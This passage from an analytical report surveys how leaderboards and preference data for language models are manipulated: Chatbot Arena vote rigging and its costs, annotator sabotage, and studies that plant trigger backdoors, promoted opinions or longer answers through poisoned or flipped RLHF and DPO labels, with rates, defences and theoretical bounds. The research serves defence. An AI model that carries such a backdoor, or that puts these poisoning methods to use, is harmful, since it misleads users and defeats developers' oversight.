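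*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, estimates how many false votes an attacker would need to raise or lower a model's ranking. The researchers added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones offline, to avoid affecting the public leaderboard. They assumed that the attacker could tell with 95% accuracy whether a reply came from the target model. In separate tests on 22 models, they reached about that accuracy for most of them.

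The table gives four of their results. The last two columns compare the false votes with all the votes on the site and with the votes on the promoted model, including the false ones.

| Simulated change in rank | False votes | Share of all votes | Share of that model's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 0.18% | 6.2% |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 0.01% | 4.9% |
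| 129th to 125th | 381 | 0.02% | 13.5% |

Because the attack concentrates false votes on one model, a tiny share of all votes can be a substantial share of that model's votes. The number of false votes needed to change a model's rank also depends on how close the neighbouring models are and how many votes they already have. For the top five models, moving one place up or down usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, but moving the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125. That model already had 77,509 votes, the most of the five.

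The attacker has to take part in many more comparisons than he votes in, because the site chooses the models. The 3,127 votes that lifted the fifth-placed model to first required 206,000 comparisons, so he would have abstained from over 98% of them. This makes the attack easier to notice and harder to carry out. If the site allowed each account 50 comparisons a day, he would have to use 138 accounts to their limit every day for a month.

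Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker could waste fewer comparisons by also voting in those that do not include the model being promoted. All the scores are fitted together, so a vote between two models can also shift the score of a third. Under favorable assumptions, 20,000 new votes cast this way raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker acted only on comparisons that included it. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough for a smaller gain.

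Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker takes part in, whereas the Google-led study counts these separately from the votes cast on the chosen model. The move from fifth place to fourth in the table took 18,000 votes by Min and colleagues' way of counting, rather than 322. Comparing "hundreds of votes" in one study with "a thousand votes" in the other therefore understates the difference between the two methods.

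Min and colleagues also tested conditions less favorable to the attacker. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the comparisons, the more efficient methods gained four to six places instead of about ten. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where a trained program had to identify them, the two methods gained about five and three places on average. These tests make the result more credible, but the votes and rankings come from 2024 and early 2025, and the simulated attacks did not have to get past the site's defenses.

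### Defences and their side effects

Both teams warned Chatbot Arena before publishing, one in August 2024 and the other in September. The site already blocked bots, limited the rate of use, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when a reply revealed a model's name. By January 2025 it was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Chatbot Arena's developers said in a note in the Google-led study that they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

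According to that study, an attack on an undefended site would cost about $440, mainly for the program that identifies models. Logins and rate limits raise the price because the attacker needs more accounts. The researchers estimate that rejecting previously used prompts would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to prepare for each new prompt. At that price, 206,000 comparisons would cost over $450,000. The researchers also acknowledge that a rich enough attacker could hire many people to vote, and that logins might change how honest users behave.

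Looking for unusual voters is less reliable. Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that repeated the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. A statistical comparison with normal voting caught some strategies but missed one of the more efficient attacks, and an attacker who imitated ordinary voters could usually avoid it. The Google-led study suggests publishing slightly altered rankings to expose anyone who imitates them, but large alterations make the rankings less useful to everyone else.

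Min and colleagues also tried discarding improbable votes. At the strictest setting, the filter removed every vote for a weaker model when the stronger one was expected to win more than 70% of the time. This reduced the attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven, but it also removes honest disagreement. If voters honestly prefer the stronger model 75% of the time, the filter deletes the other 25% of votes, and the stronger model appears to win every comparison. A model trained on the filtered votes would learn a far stronger preference than people hold.

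A ranking can also depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first on Arena by removing two of 57,477 ratings. In both ratings, the leading model had lost to one ranked 43rd or 45th, and an AI judge considered both verdicts atypical. But the researchers found these ratings by searching the finished dataset for the most influential ones, which a voter could not do in advance, and they did not claim that anyone had cheated. The two voters may have been careless, malicious or sincere.

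The same researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 ratings (2.7%) to change first place on MT-bench, and they attribute its greater stability to its 80 carefully written conversations and expert annotators. For training, however, a false vote that changes the top of a ranking may have little effect on the gap between the proxy and true objectives. If two models are so close that two votes decide their order, their scores are nearly equal before and after the change, and a policy trained on those scores would hardly differ.

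### Who might want to rig a public vote

A company has a reason to want its own model at the top, since developers use Arena rankings in marketing. It is also best able to recognise its model's replies, according to the Google-led study. Outsiders may also want a particular model at the top, because they can bet on the rankings. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, published by Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The bet pays out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31.

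Someone who holds such a bet is an unusual strategic annotator because he cares about a ranking on one day and may never use the model he votes for. If Arena finds and deletes his votes in January, a developer who trains on the cleaned data avoids their influence, but the bettor may already have collected his winnings. Castle gives a possible parallel from June 2026, when Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song after a prediction market had already paid out on its chart position. No public evidence connects those streams to the bets.

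Castle reports no abuse of Arena. An anonymous forum poster claimed to have made money by rigging Arena's votes to win such a bet, but Arena disputed that the method could have got past its defences. The claim is unverified, so it is weaker evidence than the contractor's admission of sabotage, which a reporter at least heard in an interview.

### One user's thumbs up and down

Ratings that users give inside a chatbot lead more directly to training than votes on a public leaderboard. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could plant content in a model only by writing prompts and voting replies up or down. After they trained a model on feedback that included the user's votes, it was more likely to produce the planted content in conversations with no malicious prompt. They planted made-up knowledge, insecure programming habits and fake financial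 news this way.

Unlike the company cases, this experiment measured a change in a trained model. It showed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can teach a model something specific, which removes one reason for dismissing the threat. The user's influence came from his prompts as well as his votes, because his prompts could affect which replies the model produced for rating. However, the researchers controlled both the attack and the training, so the experiment does not show that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot, or that a company's filters would have let the feedback through.

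A paid annotator usually has less control than this. The contractors on Project Lily rate replies to prompts that other people wrote, although they can choose which task to take. Contractors running a steering campaign would have to wait for suitable prompts to appear or search the queue for them.

### What detection and secrecy hide

AI use is prominent in these reports partly because reviewers can spot it more easily than other kinds of gaming. Suppose 50 annotators paste in text from a chatbot, another 50 let a chatbot choose but write their own comments, and another 50 choose answers that help a cause they support. If reviewers catch 25 of the first group, five of the second and one of the third, and the company dismisses them all, about four in five of those dismissed will have pasted text, although only one in three of the dishonest annotators did. The real detection rates are unknown,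 but an annotator who reads everything carefully and consistently favors one cause gives reviewers very little to notice.

Reviewers also accuse honest people. If 10% of annotators use a chatbot, and reviewers flag 60% of those and 5% of everyone else, 43% of the people they flag are innocent. An annotator who naturally writes like a chatbot would be at particular risk. The OpenAI guidelines tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because annotators who know the signs can hide them more easily. As a result, a wrongly accused annotator has few specifics to rebut, and the number of dismissals is a poor estimate of the number of cheats.

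Secrecy limits which cases the public hears about. The journalist Josh Dzieza said in an NPR Illinois interview (2023) that the industry forbids annotators to discuss their jobs, even with co-workers, and gives projects code names. Annotators may not know who the customer is or what they are training a model to do. Similar rules still applied to the contractors interviewed for *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), who asked for anonymity because they had no permission to speak to the press. Cox had to rely on leaked guides and an insider for basic facts about how contractors rate ChatGPT's replies.

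Under these conditions, the people most likely to talk have already lost the job and may have a grievance. The companies sell the data, so they have a reason to play the problem down. Anyone successfully steering a model has a strong reason to keep quiet. If each steering campaign had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten campaigns did. None of the company cases involves paid annotators who organised to push a model's answers in a chosen direction, but their absence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

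Secrecy may also make such steering less common. An annotator who does not know which company will use his labels, or for what, has trouble judging whether a lie would help his cause. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to someone who wants to finish early, or to a saboteur, who can pick the worse answer on any project. The rules that would hide organised steering therefore also give some reason to expect low effort to be more common than steering among contractors. This reasoning doesn't apply to public voters, who can see the models' names as soon as they have voted.

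A developer could measure the overall problem without waiting for leaks by having trusted experts relabel a random sample of the comparisons that contractors labeled. Honest disagreement makes this slow, as it does when checking a single annotator. If someone had reversed 2% of the delivered labels at random, the experts would have to relabel about 10,000 comparisons to distinguish the effect from chance. The audit would not show who was responsible or why they did it.

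## How small a share of bad labels does damage

Since 2023, researchers have corrupted public preference datasets, trained models on them and measured the effect. Some report damage when 0.5% of the labels are bad, while one attack needed 25%. Most of these figures are compatible, because the researchers defined damage differently and gave the adversary different powers.

The true objective here is the developer's standard for a good answer, usually harmlessness or helpfulness, as reflected in the original labels. Those labels already contain honest disagreement and probably some careless clicks, so "clean" data means only original data the researchers didn't change. The contamination rates measure the share of data they changed or added.

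### The reward model fails before the policy does

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an adversarial annotator who wants to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word or phrase called a trigger. The annotator writes prompts that contain the trigger and ask for harmful content, and labels the more harmful answer as better. Anyone who knows the trigger could then get harmful answers from the finished chatbot, which would seem safe to everyone else. The experiment used Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons, and versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

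Trained on clean data, the 7B reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score in 73% of test comparisons, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced this to 42.5% when the trigger was present, so the reward model favored the harmful answer more often than not. Poisoning 5% of the data reduced it to 28%, and poisoning 10% reduced it to 27%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary comparisons would not have noticed the poisoning.

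The policy was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, and used a clean reward model to score its answers to 224 test prompts. For both model sizes, they had to poison about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons, for the backdoor to work in the policy. A rate of 3% was enough if they ran PPO for two passes over the data instead of one or poisoned only prompts about murder, but in the second case the backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

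"Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" calls RLHF "surprisingly robust" and suggests that poisoning 5% of the labels might be impractical for a real attacker. That depends on the size of the workforce. In a workforce the size of InstructGPT's, two contractors could supply 5% of the labels. On a project with 10,000 contractors, it would take about 500.

The two thresholds differ because the attacker labels the comparisons that train the reward model, but the policy writes its own answers and must produce a harmful one before the reward model can reward it. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 1,000, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1. The formula for the best policy gives a harmful answer a probability of 13% if it scores 0.5 higher than a harmless one, and 96% if it scores 1 higher. A reward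 model can therefore prefer harmful answers by too small a margin for the policy to give them often. A higher contamination rate makes the reward model more confident and also puts the trigger into more of the prompts that PPO trains on.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason for the robustness. Honest annotators often disagree, so RLHF already has to work with noisy labels, which may also help it resist poisoned ones. But the reward model, which learns directly from the labels, failed when 0.5% of them were poisoned. The resistance appeared in the later stage, where the attacker supplies no labels.

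Attacks that plant content, like those that remove a safeguard, depend on what the policy already tends to write. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who adds new comparisons to a dataset. The added answers praise or criticise a target such as Coca Cola or refugees, without a trigger. They added 2,000 comparisons (4.6%) to Anthropic's helpfulness data and 3,500 (1%) to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which consists of votes on Reddit.

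The poisoned reward models scored the planted answers above the original best answers in 80–95% of test comparisons on average. For the policy, Baumgärtner and colleagues used FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and the policy was trained on the selected answers. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and opinion.

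The attack always worked if the model already produced the planted content in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. With one exception, it failed if the reward model preferred the planted answers less than 82.8% of the time. The 1% rate for SHP understates how much data the attacker planted. The attacker's answers also made up 5.1% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers.

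### Random flips and selected flips

An annotator who can only choose between answers has less power than one who writes the prompts or the answers. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who could only flip labels, but who could see the whole dataset and choose which ones to flip. The attacker wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost customers more when a company charges by length. The experiment used LLaMA-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness.

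With clean labels, the model's answers averaged 63 tokens (word fragments). When the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, the average rose to 74 tokens if he chose randomly among labels whose reversal would favor longer answers, and to 86 if he chose more carefully. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 57% of prompts with random flips and 73% with selected ones. Two equally wordy models would each give the longer answer about half the time, so the random flips had a small effect.

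Selection also made the attack harder to notice. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7% with random flips but only to 9.9% with selected ones. When Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve safety, the selected flips increased the average length to 116 tokens, and 16.7% of answers were harmful. At flip rates from 3% to 20%, selected flips produced longer answers and fewer harmful ones than random flips did, but at 1% they did not.

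Pathmanathan and colleagues report a much larger advantage from choosing which labels to flip. They trained three 7B models with DPO on the harmlessness dataset that Rando and Tramèr had used, again with a trigger and flipped labels. According to their summary, flipping a selected 0.5% of the labels did about as much harm as flipping 4–5% at random.

The damage from 0.5% selected flips comes closest to matching that from 4% random flips on one measure and after long training. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama-2 7B's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% selected flips, 3.43 with 4% random flips and 2.93 with 5% random flips. After two passes, the selected flips scored only 2.09, compared with 2.45 for 4% random flips and 2.93 for 5%. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the selected flips scored lower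 even after five passes, at 2.46 compared with 3.02 for 4% random flips and 4.26 for 5%.

To select labels this way, the attacker needs a copy of the developer's model trained on clean data. A different model may not work as a substitute, because the most useful comparisons varied from model to model. The set for Llama-2 had almost nothing in common with the other two, and the sets for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22% when each held 0.5% of the data. A contractor who sees only his own queue could not select labels this way, so his flips would do less damage per label than the ones in these experiments, unless the tasks he receives happen to suit his aim.

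Choosing which comparisons to poison does not always do more damage than poisoning at random. Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the comparisons in which one answer was far more harmful than the other. At a poisoning rate of 3%, this reduced the reward model's accuracy when the trigger was present to 29%, compared with 38% for random poisoning, but at 0.5% random poisoning did more damage. They judged the two methods to be very close overall.

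### One narrow behavior or a general decline

Triggers are a large part of why a low rate of false labels can do damage. Honest annotators don't use the secret word, so every label on a triggered prompt is false, even if these labels make up only 0.5% of the dataset. This is the extreme case of concentrated corruption. Without a trigger, honest labels on similar prompts counteract the false ones.

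Pathmanathan and colleagues compared flipping labels with and without a trigger on Mistral 7B. Without a trigger, they had to flip 25% of the labels, carefully selected, to do as much harm as flipping 50% at random, which leaves the labels with no information. Even random flips with a trigger did more harm than selected flips without one.

A backdoor and a general decline also affect different people. Few ordinary prompts contain the trigger, so a backdoor adds almost nothing to the average true-value loss over ordinary use, though the loss on triggered prompts can be large. Rates of 0.5% for one kind of damage and 25% for the other are both correct, but neither is a general threshold for RLHF.

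The planted opinions in *Best-of-Venom* are an intermediate case, because every user could see them. For all six targets, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers praised the target after training on the poisoned helpfulness data. The same was true for four of the six with SHP. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack can be too aggressive, since the model mentions the target even when the prompt is unrelated. A developer who read a few dozen answers would notice these mentions.

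Criticism was harder to plant than praise, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers. The clean reward models may explain part of this difference. On the helpfulness data, the clean model already preferred praise of the target to the original best answer in 31% of comparisons, but it preferred criticism in only 14%. Criticism had no such disadvantage on SHP, so this explanation is incomplete.

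The damage also depends on which behavior the bad labels favor. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favor exclamation marks instead of length, the share of answers containing one rose from 1.7% to 76%. Exclamation marks are easy to add to almost any answer, whereas a longer answer needs more content.

### The same rate in 22 models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the result depends on the model by using DPO to train 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the first test, the attacker changed 3% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data, adding a trigger to the prompt and a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration to the preferred answer. Averaged over the four subjects, the frequency of mentions on triggered prompts rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 in Qwen-1.5 14B.

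Model size does not explain the difference. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, while the larger of two Yi models was more resistant than the smaller. The choice of trigger had an equally large effect. With eight triggers, all at 3%, the rise in mentions of Tesla ranged from 5 to 97 points in Llama-3 8B. Results from one model and one trigger are therefore weak evidence of the rate at which another model would fail.

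In the second test, Fu and colleagues added a trigger and flipped labels in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for several qualities. On prompts with the trigger, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, as measured by an independent reward model. Honesty fell by at most 12 points, and by less than 1 in three models. On prompts without the trigger, most poisoned models stayed within 2 points of the clean ones in both tests.

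A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were never in the data. Fu and colleagues poisoned prompts that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. The helpfulness score of Llama-3 8B then also fell on prompts that gave the year as 2026 or 2027, from about 63 to between 28 and 32, but it did not fall on prompts with earlier years. A developer who searched the dataset for the exact triggers would therefore underestimate how often the behavior could appear.

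They also varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions grew roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and mentions of Tesla, the fitted line is

ln f = 93.94r − 7.22,

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the contamination rate. This gives 0.07% of answers with clean data, 0.19% at r = 1%, 1.2% at 3% and 8% at 5%. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 2.6.

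Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behavior substantially. The fitted line for Phi-2 suggests a milder effect, because the first 1% of poison adds only about one mention per 900 answers, and the growth comes at higher rates. The lines also cannot hold over the whole range for every model. For Llama-3 8B and mentions of Trump, the line passes 100% at a rate of 2.7%. For Qwen-1.5 14B and Tesla, it predicts 6.5% at a rate of 3%, where the main experiment found a rise of 65 points. The lines describe a tendency, but they do not provide a threshold and are not reliable for rates outside those tested.

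### DPO and a separate reward model

DPO appears easier to poison than PPO, but the thresholds of 0.5% for DPO and 5% for PPO do not establish that it is ten times easier. Pathmanathan and colleagues make a similar comparison, though they give the PPO threshold as 4% rather than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr report. DPO may be easier to poison because it trains the policy directly on the answers in the dataset, including the harmful ones that the attacker labelled as better, so the policy does not have to generate them itself.

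But the two figures also differ in how the attacker chose the labels. With random flips, Llama-2 7B behaved much the same under DPO as under PPO. After two training passes, GPT-4 rated its answers at about 2.0 with 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the data poisoned, 2.45 with 4%, and 2.93 with 5%. Most of DPO's apparent weakness in this comparison therefore comes from how the attacker selected the labels to flip. A fair test would use the same poisoned labels, number of passes and scoring method for both DPO and PPO.

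Later work has not produced a simple ranking of DPO and RLHF by their resistance to poisoning. The theoretical analysis in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) suggests that the more the attacker's target differs from the starting model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near that model, compared with RLHF. DPO could therefore be more resistant to attacks that aim for a large change.

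Recent experiments confirm that poisoning still works through DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) described a test in which poisoning 10% of the comparisons from Anthropic's data taught two models to express a negative view of AI when a prompt touched on a certain subject. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned comparisons, and the attack also worked on new prompts. Their scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved with training, so a developer who judged the data by that benchmark might have kept it.

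The table lists the main results by date. The rates measure different things, so a lower rate in one row does not mean a stronger attack or a weaker model than in another.

| Study | Model | Dataset | Rate | What the adversary could change | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama-2 7B | Anthropic, harmlessness | 0.5% | Prompts and labels | Reward model's accuracy with trigger | Fell from 73% to 42.5% |
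| Rando and Tramèr | Llama-2 7B and 13B | Anthropic, harmlessness | 5% | Prompts and labels | Harmfulness of PPO policy with trigger | Backdoor worked |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 5% | Labels only | Share of PPO policy's answers longer than clean model's | 73% with selected flips, 57% with random |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL | SHP | 1%, plus 5.1% of fine-tuning examples | New comparisons and answers | Praise of target in top-ranked answers | At least 95% of answers for 4 of 6 targets |
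| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL | Anthropic, helpfulness | 4.6%, plus 2.3% of fine-tuning examples | New comparisons and answers | Praise of target in top-ranked answers | At least 95% of answers for 6 of 6 targets |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | Anthropic, harmlessness | 0.5% | Prompts and labels | Harmfulness of DPO policy with trigger, rated 1 to 5 after five passes | 3.42 with selected flips, 2.26 with random |
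| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Anthropic, harmlessness | 25% | Labels only | Harmfulness of DPO policy, no trigger | Selected flips matched 50% random flips |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models | Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3% | Prompts and preferred answers | Mentions of target by DPO policy with trigger | Rose by 0.7 to 82 points |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models | UltraFeedback | 5% | Prompts and labels | Helpfulness of DPO policy with trigger | Fell by 21 to 58 points |
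| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Two models | Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | 10% | Training comparisons | Negative view of AI from DPO policy with trigger | More frequent, while benchmark score still improved |

### What an attack has to cost

Experiments can show the rate of bad labels at which one attack works, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. Theoretical work can address how many labels any attacker would need. Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset until the trained policy is within a chosen distance of his target. He knows everything about the training process and can produce an answer with whatever features he needs. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of comparisons he must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

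Suppose there are 1,000 honest labels comparing answers A and B, and 881 of them favor A. An attacker has to add 762 labels for B to produce a tie. With 10,000 honest labels split the same way, he has to add 7,620. Because all the honest labels still count, the number he needs is a fixed proportion of them.

An attacker who can flip labels instead of adding them needs only half as many, because each flip removes a vote for A and adds one for B. Rates for added and flipped labels are therefore not equivalent when honest labels oppose the attacker. If he introduces a subject that no honest label covers, such as a trigger, he has little to outvote.

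The result concerns forcing the whole policy close to a target. An attack can need only a tiny share of the data if the target differs from the honest policy on only a few prompts, so the result does not mean that every attack needs a large share. The share needed depends on what the existing comparisons cover and, when there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, on β and on how far the target is from that model.

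In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published a matching analysis of flipped labels for DPO with log-linear policies, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In this setting, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. The attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to the total required to reach the target. Sometimes no such set exists, and deciding whether one does is computationally hard in general.

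The direction of each flip's shift matters as much as the number of flips. Suppose the attacker needs a total shift of 6, and each flip contributes at most 1. Six flips could be enough if they all pushed in exactly the right direction. But suppose the comparisons are diverse, so that no two shifts have a cosine above 0.2. A cosine of 1 means two shifts have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Ten flips can then produce a shift of at most √(10 + 0.2 × 10 × 9), or about 5.3. Eleven also fall short by the same formula, so the attacker needs at least twelve. An attacker can need fewer flips when a dataset has many near-identical comparisons.

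Such a calculation can prove that no attack within a given budget reaches the target, but failing to rule out an attack does not prove that one exists. The guarantee also relies on fixed features. In a neural network, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so a developer cannot simply add up the shifts in advance.

Yang and colleagues ran small experiments. In one, they took 50 comparisons from SHP, flipped seven of them (14%) and used the resulting shift as the attacker's target. Two algorithms then had to work out which seven labels to flip, and both succeeded. Retraining on the flipped labels moved about 11% of the policy's probability to different answers. The test shows that an attacker can find the right labels efficiently when a solution exists. The researchers built the solution in, so the test doesn't measure how often a real attacker would have one.

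In the formula of Yang and colleagues, a smaller penalty weight β makes each label flip weaker, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found in experiments that a smaller β made models easier to poison. These results seem to conflict because the formula holds the required shift fixed, whereas in practice that shift also changes with β. A weaker penalty lets both honest and false labels move the policy further.

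### Defences and their limits

The experiments tested attacks far more thoroughly than defences. The simplest defence, checking the reward model on clean comparisons, fails because poisoned models score as well as unpoisoned ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, the reward model for the helpfulness data was right on 71.8% of clean test comparisons both before and after poisoning.

Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of labels that fit the model worst and then retrained it. This is similar to one round of trimming, which has theoretical guarantees when rewards are linear. The share of answers longer than the clean model's fell only from 73% to 65%, so most of the attack survived. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. This is probably because the attacker had avoided flips that would look badly wrong, so the filter removed many honest labels instead.

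Changing the training loss did not help much either. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama-2 7B, using flipped labels and a trigger. Ordinary DPO lost an average of 30 points of helpfulness and harmlessness on triggered prompts. Robust DPO lost 29, as expected, because its correction assumes that the flips are random. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant designed to reduce overfitting, did best, losing 23. But on prompts without a trigger, the helpfulness of the poisoned IPO model differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

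A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model and fewer passes over the data each reduced the effect of poison in the DPO experiments. Both changes probably also reduce what the model learns from honest labels, but Pathmanathan and colleagues did not measure this. Choosing a different model size is no defence, because neither larger nor smaller models were consistently safer.

In the most promising result, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model pick the best answers from their poisoned language models. The reward model seldom picked an answer with the planted content unless most of the available answers contained it. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's labels from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the supervised fine-tuning data, so that an attacker who reaches one source does not control both.

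This test only simulated the defence. The clean reward model ranked answers from models that had already trained with the poisoned one, and nobody then trained a policy on its choices. Separating the two sources achieves nothing if the attacker contributes to both. The method also does not carry over directly to DPO, which has no separate reward model to protect.

Rando and Tramèr also mention, but did not test, having one annotator write the prompt and another choose between the answers. Someone who planted a trigger in a prompt would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague to label the harmful answer as better. Their attack also assumes that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, and that nobody checks the labels. If the developer changed either practice, an attacker might have to poison far more than 5% of the data for the backdoor to reach the policy,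 but the experiment did not measure this.

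## Whether more labels can close the gap

A developer who suspects that some of her labels are bad can buy more labels, which reduces random error. If annotators honestly choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, 100 labels will usually put A's share between 50% and 70%, and 10,000 will usually put it between 59% and 61%. Anthropic took a similar approach in 2022. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the company banned a few annotators whose work was very poor but did not filter the rest by agreement, hoping that a large and varied dataset would work about as well as a smaller, more closely checked one.

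More labels also help against an attacker who can supply only a fixed number of them, since 500 false labels distort a dataset with 10,000 honest labels far less than one with 1,000. They do not help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the annotators, because the number of false labels then grows with the dataset.

More labels do not average out errors that point in one direction, even when nobody is lying. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example in which working conditions raise one answer's share of annotators' choices from 50% to 53% on some kind of prompt, which adds 0.12 to that answer's fitted lead. With 500 labels, the developer could not distinguish the lead from a tie. With 50,000, she would be confident that it lay between 0.10 and 0.14, although the true lead is zero. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets sampling error aside and still concludes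 that when annotators favor answers that agree with the user, the learned reward favors agreement too.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Answer A can get 60% of the votes in two different worlds. In the honest world, A is the better answer and 60% of annotators sincerely choose it. In the manipulated world, B is better and only 40% of honest annotators choose A, but a third of all annotators always choose A. A's share is then ⅔ × 40% + ⅓ = 60%.

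If 6,000 of 10,000 labels favor A, that result is equally likely in both worlds, so it is not evidence for either. A developer who starts by giving manipulation a 10% chance should still give it 10% after a million labels. Her reward model will give A a lead of 0.41 in both worlds, although A's true lead in the manipulated world is −0.41.

If a developer knows who gave each label, it can identify a bloc of annotators who choose alike, but it can't tell whether they are reporting their real preferences. Suppose every annotator labels many comparisons between a frank answer and a flattering one, and a third of them always choose the flattering one while the others choose it 40% of the time. The labels would be the same whether that third sincerely loved flattery or were misreporting their preferences.

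*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for users who are biased rather than dishonest. The user repeatedly picks an option, perceives the outcome as a success or a failure, and learns from that perception. A static bias distorts his perception in the same way every time. Suppose he perceives only 20% of successes as successes but 80% of failures as successes. If one option succeeds 30% of the time and another 60%, he will perceive them as succeeding 62% and 44% of the time, so he comes to prefer the worse one. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 62% and 44% of the time would behave in exactly the same way. No method based only on the choices can do better than guess which of the two users made them, however many choices it uses.

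Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes tell the users apart by intervening. If she makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up. A user with confirmation bias, who explains away failures of an option he already believes in, keeps choosing it. They prove that a finite run of failures is enough to tell the two apart if the biased user is confident enough at the start. The test can fail to detect a static bias, because a user who misses some successes but recognises every failure will also give up the option. It would probably also fail to detect a liar who recognised the test and acted like an unbiased user until it ended.

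Outside knowledge can also break the tie. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward that adds up an answer's weighted scores on a written rubric, and suggests fixing the sign of each item's weight. If the weight on flattery can never be positive, the labels can affect how heavily the reward penalises flattery but cannot make the reward favour it. A flattering answer can still win if the grader fails to recognise it as flattering. The method also works only where the developer already knows which sign is right. The paper left two items about political arguments unconstrained, and a campaign might well choose such a subject.

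### Gaikwad's lower bound

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad tries to measure how much labels can reveal when some of them are biased. The feedback is biased in a share α of contexts, which here means prompts. In those contexts the labels depart from an even split by ε, so ε = 0.1 means a split of 60 to 40. (This ε is not a contamination rate.) The stake γ is the true value that the policy loses if it picks the wrong answer there. After n labels, Gaikwad's theorem puts the worst-case true-value loss at no less than

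(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 2ε · ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)).

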